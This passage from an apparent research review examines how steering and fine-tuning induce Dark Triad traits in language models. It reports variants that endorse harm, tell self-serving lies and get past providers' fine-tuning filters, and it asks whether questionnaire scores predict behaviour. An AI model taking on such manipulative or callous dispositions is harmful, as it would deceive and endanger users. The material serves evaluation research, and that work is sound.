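To choose how strongly to steer the model, the researchers tried one, three and five features at strengths from 0.1 to 0.4 and settled on three features at 0.4. They compared these settings using the SD3 and their own behavioural test, the same two measures they used for the main result. The scores at 0.4 therefore show roughly how far steering could shift results on these tests before the output broke down, rather than the effect of a typical setting.

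The behavioural test has 12 short scenarios about exploitation, deception, callousness, aggression and grandiosity, including the one about reporting a colleague's error. Nobody has validated the test independently. It also used the same system prompt as the questionnaires, which told the model that it was taking a personality questionnaire, so the test is less distinct from self-description than its name implies. Berg and Lulla ran each condition five times.

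| Measure (1 to 5) | No steering | Dose 0.2 | Dose 0.4 | Features chosen by label, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | 1.38 | 1.60 | 2.15 | 1.33 |
| SD3 | 2.56 | 2.72 | 3.31 | 2.96 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.92 | 3.67 | 3.50 | 3.80 |
| Prosocial empathy | 5.00 | 4.57 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Callousness | 1.77 | 2.53 | 3.73 | 3.00 |
| Affective dissonance | 1.25 | 1.47 | 2.33 | 1.93 |

Both main scores rose with the dose. Within the SD3, psychopathy rose most, from 1.65 to 3.00, while Machiavellianism rose by 0.56 and narcissism by 0.36. The psychopathy score alone, like GPT-3's scores, could come from random answering. But Machiavellianism started at the midpoint, 3.00, and moved away from it. On the behavioural test, the rating for taking credit for a team's work rose from 2.00 to 4.00, while the ratings for both deception scenarios stayed at 1.00. Random answering is unlikely to explain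 these results, because it would have pulled all of them toward the middle.

The last four rows come from the ACME. Berg and Lulla split its affective resonance scale into prosocial empathy (care for others) and callousness. At the higher dose, callousness roughly doubled and prosocial empathy fell by a full point. A general tendency to agree with statements would not explain both changes. Cognitive empathy fell by only 0.42, and Berg and Lulla compare this overall pattern to that of people high in dark traits.

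The resemblance is weaker at the lower dose. Cognitive empathy should have stayed intact, but it fell by 0.25, slightly more than the 0.22 rise in affective dissonance, one of the traits that should have changed. The ACME also relies on self-report, so a steered model that still rates itself highly at reading emotions may or may not have kept the skill.

With five features at 0.4, the model gave a valid rating on only 3 of the 12 scenarios in the behavioural test, even though Berg and Lulla allowed up to four retries for each. The average of those three ratings rose to 4.00, which would be the strongest steering result in the study if judged by the average alone. On the SD3, the same five features still produced valid answers to 25 of the 27 statements, with an average of 3.68. Each figure comes from a single run, but they show that a dose can look safe on one test and make most answers invalid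 on another, and that averaging only the valid answers can hide this failure.

Steering three features at 0.4 may also have damaged the model, and its questionnaire answers might not show this, since a model can often produce a single digit when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph. None of Berg and Lulla's five instruments measures knowledge or reasoning. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) measured both in the same model, steered with a commercial tool that also picks SAE features by contrast. Across 14 styles, such as "humorous" and "misleading", steering cut accuracy on 171 MMLU questions from 85.5 to 73.4 per cent and coherence from 4.9 to 3.9 out of 5. Izawa and colleagues saw almost no loss on MMLU, but Sprejer and colleagues had the model reason in writing before it answered, which gives incoherent text more chance to affect the answer. Berg and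 Lulla used different features and doses, so the size of the loss may not carry over to their study.

### Features chosen by their labels

Berg and Lulla also tried an easier way to find features, by searching the labels for words such as "Machiavellian" and "narcissistic". This gave three different features, labelled "threats", "narcissistic" and "Machiavellian concepts". At a dose of 0.4, these features raised the SD3 score from 2.56 to 2.96, but the behavioural score fell slightly, to 1.33. A repeat with less randomness in the model's answers gave nearly the same numbers.

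A plausible reason for the split is that a label describes the text on which a feature becomes active, and a feature that is active when the model reads about narcissists does not necessarily make it act like one. Amplifying such a feature may make the model use more of the trait's vocabulary, which would show up on a questionnaire full of those words. Contrastive search starts from answers that the model wrote in character, so it is more likely to find features that influence what the model writes.

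Berg and Lulla conclude that the method of finding features determines how deep the intervention goes, but their results support a narrower claim. They appear to have chosen the steering strength of 0.4 through a grid search on the contrastive features, and 0.4 may not steer the labelled features equally strongly. At 0.8, the labelled features might have changed the behavioural score. They also affected more than self-description, since they made the model endorse harm in moral dilemmas about as often as the contrastive features did. Evaluators can safely conclude that a feature's label is no evidence of what the feature does, and that SD3 scores can rise without any change on a second test.

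### Do the three features reinforce one another?

Berg and Lulla tested each contrastive feature alone at 0.4 and report that the combination had a larger effect than the sum of the three separate effects, but their own averages do not support this. They call the reported effect synergy and take it as evidence of separate pathways that interact.

| Feature amplified | Behavioural score | Gain over 1.38 |
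|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and control | 1.57 | 0.19 |
| Disregard for societal expectations | 1.72 | 0.34 |
| Acting without consequences | 1.70 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the three gains | | 0.85 |
| All three together | 2.15 | 0.77 |

The combined gain is larger than any single one but smaller than their sum, so on average the features overlap slightly.

The evidence for synergy comes from two of the 12 scenarios. When all three features were steered together, the model's willingness to let a profitable misunderstanding stand rose from 2.00 to 3.60, and its willingness to retaliate for a public insult rose from 2.00 to 3.40. Both scores stayed near 2.00 when any single feature was steered, and the highest single-feature score that Berg and Lulla report for retaliation is 2.40.

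The combination added roughly 9.2 rating points across the whole test, 3.0 of them on these two scenarios and about 6.2 on the other ten. The single features added about 10.2 points in total, almost all on those ten scenarios. The combination therefore added much more than the sum of the features' separate effects on the two scenarios, but considerably less on the other ten.

Both patterns can arise without any interaction between features inside the model, because the same increase in log-odds changes the probability by different amounts depending on where the scenario starts. Suppose that each feature adds 2 to the log-odds of a darker answer, as in the equation that Bigelow and colleagues fitted. If the log-odds start at −4, the darker answer has a 2 per cent chance. One feature raises this to 12 per cent and all three raise it to 88 per cent, which looks like strong synergy. If the log-odds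 start at 0, one feature raises the chance from 50 to 88 per cent and all three raise it to just under 100 per cent, which looks like redundancy.

Steering three features at 0.4 also changes the activations more than steering one. Berg and Lulla did not test a single feature above 0.4, so we don't know whether a larger dose of the manipulation feature, for example, would have had the same effect on the two scenarios. In their trial runs, one feature raised the SD3 score by 0.01 and three raised it by 0.75. There may be a threshold, but they ran each setting only once and did not try the other two features alone on that test.

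The item-level results are better evidence that the features differ. The manipulation feature raised ratings on exploitation scenarios but not on aggression or callousness. "Acting without consequences" was the only feature that made the model more willing to ignore bullying, raising its rating from 1.00 to 2.00. But with only two or three scenarios for each kind of behaviour, a change on one scenario can look like a distinct profile.

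Combining directions can also fail. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B toward all 171 pairs of 19 traits, with each vector at full strength. Both traits appeared in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both weakened considerably in the remaining 40. Some of these failures may have occurred because the steering was too strong, since a pair of vectors usually pushes harder than one. To show that dark traits reinforce one another, an evaluator would need to compare the combination with single vectors of the same total strength.

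### Which traits steer well

Bas and Novak's comparison of 50 behaviours is the broadest that includes all three dark traits. They built each vector from five prompts encouraging the behaviour, five discouraging it, and 20 questions. They added the vector to the model's activations at layer 15 and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100. They compared the results with those from telling the same model to act out the behaviour.

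| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, including the dark traits | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Characters such as pirates or vegans | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak argue that steering can shift a general disposition but cannot supply facts, such as what Marie Curie discovered. Their average results fit this argument, but their dose experiment does not fit it well, because personality and misalignment peaked lower than characters did and faded at smaller doses. Steered answers were also much worse than prompted ones, averaging 49 for coherence and 44 for relevance to the question, compared with about 88 and 80.

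The gap between the positive and negative examples was almost uncorrelated with steering success (−0.05), so it was not a useful way to predict which traits would steer well. Using more examples helped. For a vegan character, for instance, a vector built from a larger set could be applied more strongly before quality collapsed.

The average for misalignment combines widely different results. Steering beat prompting by more than 60 points for hallucination, the invention of facts, and also did well for power-seeking and sycophancy. But the psychopathic trait scored lower under steering than under prompting on a Llama model. Bas and Novak report this only in a chart caption, which names Llama-2-70B as the baseline, whereas the rest of the study uses Llama-3.1-8B. The result is a reason to test psychopathy separately rather than assume it responds to steering like the other traits in its category.

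This seems to conflict with Berg and Lulla's study, in which SD3 scores rose most for psychopathy. But their model started lowest on that trait, so its score had the most room to rise. Bas and Novak compared steering with a prompt, and in Berg and Lulla's study, too, a Machiavellian prompt raised the scores far more than steering did. The two teams also used different models, kinds of vector and tests. Giving a 1-to-5 rating is easier for a steered model than writing a free answer, which has to be both callous and coherent.

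Other work suggests that visible style is the easiest thing to steer. In Zeng and colleagues' survey, the five traits that increased most in Qwen3-8B were hyperbole, rudeness, rigid adherence to protocol, hallucination and emotional over-involvement with a patient. Traits such as goal-directedness hardly changed, partly because the models already scored high on them. Steering could amplify 16 of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B but only seven in gpt-oss-20b. The 19 included evil but none of the three dark traits by name. Zeng and colleagues did not compare their vectors with random ones, so some of these increases may be a general effect of disturbing the model.

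Self-interest may be the most promising of the traits related to the dark triad. It is the low end of agreeableness in *PERSONA*, and low agreeableness is the only Big Five trait that Paulhus and Williams found in all three dark traits. According to Lambert, personality scores changed almost linearly with steering strength for nine of the ten vectors in *PERSONA*. Those scores measure the Big Five, however, and a disagreeable model is not necessarily manipulative or callous.

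## Inducing the traits by fine-tuning

Steering requires access to a model's internals, but fine-tuning sometimes does not, because OpenAI and Google have offered it as a service for models whose weights they keep private. Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned seven models, six of them closed, toward the dark traits. They studied people first to get a human pattern to compare the models with.

### The human profile

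They recruited 318 adults online and gave them the SD3, the ACME and several tasks. In one task, participants earned money by inflating a virtual balloon without bursting it. Others involved gambling, seizing resources by stealth in a computer game, deception and 20 moral dilemmas. Because of technical problems, only 277 people had complete data.

Each dilemma has two versions, which give a weak and a strong reason for the same kind of harmful act. Berg and Lulla, who used dilemmas from the same source, list one about animal testing, done to develop cosmetics in one version and to cure AIDS in the other. Psychologists call the cosmetics version congruent because the testing is wrong both under a rule against harm and when judged by its consequences. They call the AIDS version incongruent because the two standards conflict.

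Lulla and colleagues looked for predictors of each trait using LASSO, a form of regression that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. Each remaining coefficient is the change in trait score associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the predictor. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation in trait scores the regression predicted among participants left out of the fitting.

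| Trait | Main predictors | Variation predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | Affective resonance (−0.20), affective dissonance (−0.20), endorsing harm in incongruent dilemmas (+0.13) | 26% |
| Narcissism | Affective dissonance (−0.16), cognitive empathy (+0.14), self-serving lies (+0.09) | None |
| Psychopathy | Affective dissonance (−0.31), affective resonance (−0.13) | 54% |

Affective dissonance has negative coefficients because this study keeps the ACME's standard scoring, in which low scores indicate sadism. Berg and Lulla reversed that scale; subtracting a score from 6 converts between the two versions.

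For narcissism, the regression did slightly worse than guessing the average score for everyone. This sample therefore gives only weak support to the idea that narcissists read emotions well and lie for gain, although Lulla and colleagues later count it among the human patterns that their models reproduce. They also call affective dissonance the central deficit behind all three traits, and it was the strongest predictor, or tied for strongest, in every regression. But in a network analysis of how strongly each SD3 and ACME score was tied to the others, affective resonance ranked first (1.21), psychopathy second, and affective dissonance third (1.00).

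### From questionnaire to training data

To fine-tune the models, the researchers turned older questionnaires, each measuring a single trait, into training examples. The Machiavellian set has 36 statements, the narcissistic set 40 and the psychopathic set 64. Every example gives the answer that scores highest for the trait. In a typical one, the user asks how the model would respond to a statement that recommends flattering powerful people, and the model answers that it strongly agrees. It strongly disagrees with a statement that honesty is always best.

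A model trained only on agreement might learn to agree with everything, so the researchers reworded some statements until half the answers in each set were "strongly agree" and half were "strongly disagree".

These sets are tiny. By comparison, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 models on 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 examples of insecure code. In the dark-trait sets, only one word of each answer, "agree" or "disagree", depends on the statement, so the Machiavellian set amounts to 36 yes-or-no choices. By Donoway and colleagues' argument, training on so few choices probably selected a character the model already had instead of teaching it a new one.

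Berg and Lulla drew on the same questionnaires but found such one-word answers useless for steering. This may be because the answers were balanced. If the dark and kind sets each contain as many agreements as disagreements, the two words cancel out when the researcher compares the sets as wholes. Fine-tuning avoids this because it ties each answer to its own statement.

Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned four dark variants of each base model, one on each trait's set of statements and one on all three sets combined. They also trained four "light" variants of each on the opposite answers to the same statements. The seven base models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini version of each, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B, which made 56 variants in all. The GPT models got a shorter psychopathy set because 20 of its 64 statements broke OpenAI's usage policies.

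The training data also came with a standing instruction, which described the model as a research model that simulates personality profiles and whose behaviour should reflect the traits in the earlier examples. The researchers added it so that the models would not copy the training answers too rigidly. As they stress, the examples contain no explicit instruction to deceive, manipulate or endorse harm. But the standing instruction is to act out a profile, so the model may have learned to play a part on request. If the instruction was also present during testing, the scores reflect prompting as well as training.

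### How far the scores moved

Each variant took every test five times, as did the untouched models. The table shows the SD3 scores, averaged over the seven base models.

| Variant | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellian | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissistic | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathic | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
| All three sets | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

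Random answering cannot explain these results, because it would leave every score near 3. The number of examples does not explain them either. The variant trained on all three sets averaged 3.77 across its three scores, while the Machiavellian variant averaged 3.89 with less than a third as many training statements. On the same questionnaire, Llama scored 3.31 with Berg and Lulla's steering and 4.66 with a short Machiavellian prompt.

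The light variants averaged 1.89. Lulla and colleagues compare this with a baseline of 2.73, which looks like a mistake, because it is also their baseline for Machiavellianism alone. The baseline scores for the three traits average 2.51, which would make the drop 0.62 points instead of 0.84.

Scores varied widely among the fine-tuned models. The standard deviation for Machiavellianism was 0.29 in the untouched models and 0.75 in the Machiavellian variants. For affective dissonance in the psychopathic variants, it was 1.68. The maximum on a scale from 1 to 5 is about 2, which occurs when half the scores are at each end. Some of these variants must have reported considerable pleasure in suffering while others reported almost none, so few scored near the average of 2.89.

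Neither the paper nor its supplement breaks the scores down by base model, so readers cannot tell which models were easy to change, whether the shorter psychopathic training set weakened the effect on the GPT models, or how the fine-tuned Llama compares with the steered one. The training settings also differed between providers, so a model that changed little may only have been trained less intensively.

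The spread also affects the statistics. Lulla and colleagues report highly significant differences on nearly every measure, but their test counts repeated runs of the same model as separate observations. Five runs of GPT-4o provide much more evidence about GPT-4o than about language models in general. For that broader question, the sample is seven models, four of them from one company.

### One trait or three

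The training was not specific to each trait. Every dark variant, including the narcissistic and psychopathic ones, scored highest on Machiavellianism. Compared with the untouched models, they all changed most on psychopathy, the trait on which the untouched models had scored lowest.

Reading down the columns is fairer because it compares different variants on the same nine statements. Machiavellian training produced the highest Machiavellianism score. Narcissistic training produced more narcissism than the other two single-trait sets, but only 0.09 more than the Machiavellian set. On psychopathy, the Machiavellian variants scored higher than the psychopathic ones.

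A simple calculation shows how little specificity there is. Suppose that a score depended only on how dark the variant is overall and how high the trait tends to score overall. For the three single-trait variants, we would then expect

expected score = variant's average + trait's average − average of all nine scores

For narcissism in the narcissistic variants, this gives 3.620 + 3.577 − 3.724, or about 3.47. The actual score was 3.69, so training on the matching trait added about 0.22 points. It added 0.05 for Machiavellianism and 0.04 for psychopathy. The nine scores average 1.21 points above the untouched average, so almost all of the change is a general rise across the three traits.

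The training sets overlap, which probably explains part of this. All three teach Machiavellianism directly. The narcissistic set trains a model to claim that it manipulates people easily, and the psychopathic set, in nearly the same words as the Machiavellian set, endorses telling people what they want to hear.

The SD3 may account for another part. Three of its narcissism statements and two of its psychopathy statements are reverse-scored, but none of its Machiavellianism statements are. A model that strongly agreed with every statement would therefore score 5.00 on Machiavellianism, 4.11 on psychopathy and 3.67 on narcissism, and the scores of the Machiavellian and psychopathic variants follow the same order. The balanced training sets should have limited any tendency to agree, but they may not have removed it.

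Lulla and colleagues suggest instead that Machiavellianism may be a default strategy in language models. They also note that Machiavellianism and psychopathy are closer to each other in their human data than either is to narcissism. Neither idea is needed to explain the results in the table. An evaluator who wants a specifically narcissistic model would have to remove the statements about manipulation from the training set and then check that the other two scores do not rise.

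### Beyond the training questionnaires

The researchers treat the SD3 scores as proof that the models generalised, because the SD3 shares no items with the training sets. But the scores rule out little more than word-for-word memorisation, because some of the statements are very close. The narcissistic set and the SD3 both have statements about discomfort at being the centre of attention and embarrassment at compliments, in slightly different words. The psychopathic set has a statement about never having been arrested, and the SD3 has one about never having been in trouble with the law. The task is also the same, since the model still agrees or disagrees with statements about itself.

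The ACME is a somewhat harder test, because it asks about empathy instead of the dark traits.

| Variant | Cognitive empathy | Affective dissonance (low = more pleasure in suffering) |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 3.62 | 4.64 |
| Machiavellian | 3.63 | 2.39 |
| Narcissistic | 4.16 | 3.17 |
| Psychopathic | 3.84 | 2.89 |

On Berg and Lulla's version of the scale, the Machiavellian variants' scores rose from 1.36 to 3.61, about twice the change that steering produced in Llama. Their cognitive empathy did not change. This combination is the closest match in either study to the human profile of understanding feelings without sharing them.

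Lulla and colleagues present the rise in cognitive empathy among the narcissistic variants as a parallel to human narcissists, but it is less impressive than it looks. They trained the model to reject the statement that people are sometimes hard to understand, which is almost a cognitive empathy item. Even without that training, a boastful character would claim to be good at reading people, and the ACME records only the claim.

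The moral dilemmas are further from the training data in both content and format, since the model has to decide whether somebody should carry out a harmful act. In the untouched models, the share of harmful acts endorsed was 22.3 per cent in congruent dilemmas and 49.6 per cent in incongruent ones. All the dark variants endorsed more. (They also told more self-serving lies in the deception task.)

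Psychologists use such pairs to separate two influences on moral judgement. Let *C* be the share of congruent dilemmas in which the respondent rejects the harm, and *I* the same share for incongruent ones. Then

*U* = *C* − *I*  and  *D* = *I* / (1 − *U*)

Here *U* estimates how often the respondent decides by the consequences, and *D* estimates how often an aversion to harm determines the response in the remaining cases. Lulla and colleagues report only endorsement rates, but we can apply the formulas to their averages.

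| Variant | Harm endorsed, congruent | Harm endorsed, incongruent | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 22.3% | 49.6% | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Machiavellian | 54.0% | 71.2% | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Narcissistic | 40.3% | 67.5% | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Psychopathic | 50.2% | 70.6% | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| All three sets | 44.3% | 71.9% | 0.28 | 0.39 |

Lulla and colleagues describe the Machiavellian result as strategic moral flexibility, meaning a readiness to do harm when it is useful, but the results do not seem to fit this description. A strategist should give more weight to consequences, but *U* fell in the Machiavellian variants, and they became much more likely to choose harm that achieves nothing worthwhile. The large change in every dark variant was the drop in *D*.

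The Machiavellian figures could also reflect a tendency to answer "yes" regardless of the question. A model without the fine-tuning that ignored the dilemma 42 per cent of the time and just said yes would endorse harm in about 55 per cent of congruent dilemmas and 71 per cent of incongruent ones, almost exactly the rates for the Machiavellian variants. Rephrasing the question so that "yes" means refusing to do harm would show whether the variants had become more willing to endorse harm or only more likely to say yes.

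Automatic agreement at a single rate can't explain the narcissistic variants' answers, because the rate would have to be 23 per cent for the congruent dilemmas and 36 per cent for the incongruent ones. These variants were trained on statements that are mostly about attention, leadership and self-regard and hardly mention hurting anyone, yet they endorsed pointless harm almost twice as often as the original models. This is probably the study's best evidence that fine-tuning taught the models something broader than a set of answers.

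However, this result comes from models that were damaged by fine-tuning. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuned models follow instructions less well and have limited general use because they overfitted to the short answers in their training data.

### Choosing between fine-tuning and steering

Researchers can fine-tune closed models only while the owners allow it. The owner can also screen the training data, as OpenAI did with the psychopathic statements. Such screening catches statements that are objectionable on their own. The rest of the material passed because most of it consists of opinions that many people hold. Any harm would come from answering all of them the same way.

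OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can start training jobs only before 6 January 2027. On 14 January it will shut down all four GPT models in the study together with their fine-tuned versions, which make up 32 of the 56 variants. Microsoft lists 31 March 2027 as the retirement date for GPT-4o deployments on its platform. The Gemini models are no more reliable for replication. *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date*, a question on Google's developer forum, cites official documentation that gave 1 June 2026 as the shutdown date for the 2.0 models. According to Google's *model versions* page, nobody can use a model after it retires.

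Only Llama, of the seven base models, has public weights, so it is the only one other researchers can count on having access to. All seven are old. OpenAI suggests replacing its four with GPT-6 Luna, and results from GPT-4-generation models are weak evidence about how easily a current model would take on Dark Triad traits.

The effects of fine-tuning last, unlike those of steering, but some forms of fine-tuning are easy to undo. Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Removing the added weights restores the original model exactly.

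The main difference between fine-tuning and steering is in how well researchers can control a trait's strength, which they can calibrate when steering. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to steer a model toward a described trait. They measured the trait's strength at a range of settings, fitted a rising curve to the results and used it to choose the setting for any score they wanted. When they asked Qwen3-8B for sycophancy scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100, answers to new questions averaged 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5.

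Each trait needed its own curve. In a later version of the Qwen controller, a score of 60 took a setting of 1.22 for "evil" but only 0.61 for hallucination. Depending on the model, Jin and colleagues could attempt between 14 and 22 of the 28 combinations of seven traits and four target scores, and the rest were out of reach. Even so, nothing comparable exists for the fine-tuned dark traits. Every new dose would take another training run, and the four dark variants do not form a dose series because they differ in content as well as size.

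Fine-tuning may also harm a model's other abilities more for the same change in personality. In *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models*, Handa, Wu and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on two small models, using the Big Five. Fine-tuning matched the requested personality best but made the models worse at other tasks. Prompting reduced capability only a little, and steering had competitive effects. There is still no direct comparison for the dark traits. Bas and Novak name fine-tuning as one of their three methods, but they report results only for steering and prompting.

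Whether to use steering or fine-tuning also depends on the claim being tested. Steering is the better test for a latent tendency when the weights are public, because it is easier to keep the intervention weak. The realistic way to test what a paying customer could turn a closed model into is to fine-tune it through the provider's own service, with the service's filters left on.

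## Measuring what changed

Different ways of measuring an induced trait's effects can give opposite results. Both Dark Triad studies describe some of their tests as behavioural, but the results all come from numbers that the models gave in reply to described situations, and no model carried out a harmful act.

### What each kind of measure can miss

| Measure | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
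| Self-report | Rating statements in the SD3 or the ACME | Conduct that differs from the self-description |
| Vignette | Rating whether to report a colleague's error | How the model would act in a real case |
| Economic game | Sending a message that costs another player money | Selfishness, if the model ignores the payoffs |
| Observed action | An agent sending an email | Rare behaviour, and harm the model is too clumsy to carry out |

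Self-report questionnaires are easy to give, and psychologists have plenty of human scores to compare the results with. But it is usually obvious which trait a statement is about, which *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) treats as a weakness of using human questionnaires on language models. A model that has learned the idea of a callous character can give callous ratings even if nothing else about it has changed.

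Vignettes describe a particular situation, which makes the trait less obvious, but their results can depend heavily on how researchers score them. In the moral dilemmas, Berg and Lulla counted a harmful act as endorsed if the model rated it 4 or 5. With steering at a dose of 0.4, endorsement in congruent dilemmas rose from 20 to 48 per cent. Nearly all of the increase came from three of the ten scenarios: exploiting a child, smothering a baby and hiding something from a partner. The model already endorsed harm in two others without steering, and it rejected harm in the remaining five whatever the researchers did. Under steering, the model gave every act it endorsed a rating of exactly 4. With this cut-off, a shift from 3 to 4 counts as a new endorsement, but a larger shift from 1 to 3 doesn't affect the result.

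In an economic game, the payoffs define which choice is selfish, so the researcher doesn't have to judge the tone of an answer. But the model receives no money and may not take the payoffs into account. Observing the model's actions comes closest to measuring what evaluators worry about, but it requires giving the model tools and a task.

### Whether questionnaires predict behaviour

Most of the evidence on this question comes from unsteered models. Even in people, the correlation between a broad personality trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20, so a weak correlation in language models could be due to the questionnaire. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore compared Big Five questions with questions about what the model intended to do in the upcoming task. They tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty about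 confidence, and implicit bias. For each model, they varied settings such as the system prompt and the randomness of its answers, then checked whether self-reports and behaviour changed together.

Only three of the 88 correlations between Big Five scores and behavior were statistically significant, and two of those ran in the wrong direction. The questions about intentions predicted behavior much better when the model answered them in the same conversation as the task. Their average correlation was then 0.40, close to the human figure. This average leaves out implicit bias, where models that reported a stronger intention to be fair were more biased.

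Most of this agreement disappeared when the researchers put the questions and the task in separate conversations. The correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while the one for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Nine of the 11 models no longer showed a reliable positive relation overall. The earlier answers had apparently acted as an instruction, because they remained in the model's context when it started the task. An evaluator who gives a steered model the SD3 and then a behavioural test in the same conversation could therefore produce the agreement that the test was supposed to check.

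One of the two exceptions was Llama-3.3-70B, the model that Berg and Lulla steered. Its correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.66 when the conversations were separate. This is a reason to take its stated intentions seriously, but not necessarily its SD3 scores, because the SD3, like the Big Five questionnaires, measures broad traits. Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models character descriptions to follow. The descriptions made self-reports more consistent across conversations, but did not restore the relation between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lost it.

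Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether questionnaires written for people ask about the wrong things. The test used 300 new items about language model behavior, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five very consistent scales, but the scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with 151 people's ratings of the models' actual responses. Wordiness was a partial exception, at 0.40. For caution, the correlation was −0.14, although people's ratings of caution were the most reliable.

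Contreras also had other language models rate the responses. On responsiveness, meaning how well a model engages with the user and adapts to the request, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. The sample is small, and Contreras treats the gap as suggestive. It is still a reason to be cautious about steering studies that use only a language model as judge, because self-reports and the judge's ratings could both show a change that people wouldn't notice.

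Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, stayed closer to the original questionnaires. They turned questionnaire statements into over 2,200 situations where a user asks for advice, and compared the advice of 25 models with the models' own ratings of the statements. For this comparison they used only situations where people disagreed about the right choice, so that a model could not score well by knowing the accepted answer. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. Impulsiveness is part of psychopathy, so a low psychopathy score on the SD3 may not predict the advice a model gives either.

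In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) suggest why such scores look so orderly. They gave questionnaires and behavioural tasks to 56 models and concluded that response bias, such as a habit of agreeing, drives the answers more than any trait does. A questionnaire's apparent reliability depends almost entirely on the share of items for which the trait and the bias lead to opposite answers. On the SD3's Machiavellianism scale, which has no reverse-scored items, a habit of agreeing would therefore look like a perfectly consistent trait.

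*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), however, reports that differences between models' scores are stable across repeated tests, although they depend partly on the language and response format. A response bias can also be stable, so this finding does not contradict that of Meyer and colleagues.

The best evidence that personality and behavior can change together comes from prompting. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, told five models to act as people with particular Big Five profiles. Lower conscientiousness worsened results on tests of truthfulness, ethics and general knowledge, with large differences between models. But the prompt for low conscientiousness describes someone "extremely careless" and "extremely lazy", so a model that plays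 the part well should get more answers wrong. The prompt can change the questionnaire scores and the test results separately, even if neither predicts the other in a model without such a prompt.

### One push, two kinds of answer

A steering experiment can test the relation more directly, because the researcher can apply the same vector while the model fills in a questionnaire and while it performs a task. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues did this in October with four open-weight models of seven or eight billion parameters (*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, 2026). They chose risk-taking, which psychologists measure with both questionnaires and games.

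In one game, the player decides in advance how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Most cards earn points, but a losing card ends the round with a large penalty. In the other, the player decides how many times to pump up a balloon that could burst. The researchers did not play the games through. They read the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible number and calculated, for the card game,

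score = log *P*(more than 16 cards) − log *P*(16 cards or fewer)

They measured self-reports in the same way, using a Big Five questionnaire that never mentions risk and DOSPERT, a questionnaire about the likelihood of doing risky things. For each vector, they compared the scores when steering toward and away from risk, and divided the difference by the typical spread of such differences for random vectors. They counted an effect if it was more than 3.5 of these units above the average for random vectors.

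Some of the nine kinds of vector came from descriptions of a risk-taking person or of a matching Big Five profile. Others came from instructions about the game, such as to turn over as many cards as possible. For the rest, which used no description, the researchers ranked game situations by how many cards or pumps the model tended to choose, and took the difference in activations between the high and low groups.

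| Source of the vector | Effects on behaviour | Median size | Effects on self-report | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0 of 40 (both description types) | 0.7 | 31 of 40 (both description types) | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | As above | 0.4 | As above | 8.9 |
| Instructions about the game | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 6.9 on the Big Five, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | Weak and inconsistent | 1.8 |

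Vectors built from descriptions usually changed what the models said about themselves, but never reliably changed how much risk they took. One of these vectors followed the persona-vector method of Chen and colleagues. Even at eight times the standard dose, the description vectors had no more effect on how the models played the games than random vectors did.

Game instructions seemed to change both, but much of their effect on behaviour came from words about quantity. After the researchers removed directions associated with such surface cues, only 32 per cent of the effect remained, compared with 74 per cent for the vectors from the model's own choices. However, only 7 per cent of the effect of those choice-based vectors carried over from one game to the other. They seem to represent something like "more cards" or "more pumps" in a particular game, which is much narrower than a taste for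 risk.

The directions that changed behaviour were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-reports. When the researchers removed from each vector whatever it shared with the directions for the other kind of answer, it kept between 92 and 102 per cent of its effect. They could therefore mix the two:

*v* = (1 − *β*) · *B* ± *β* · *S*

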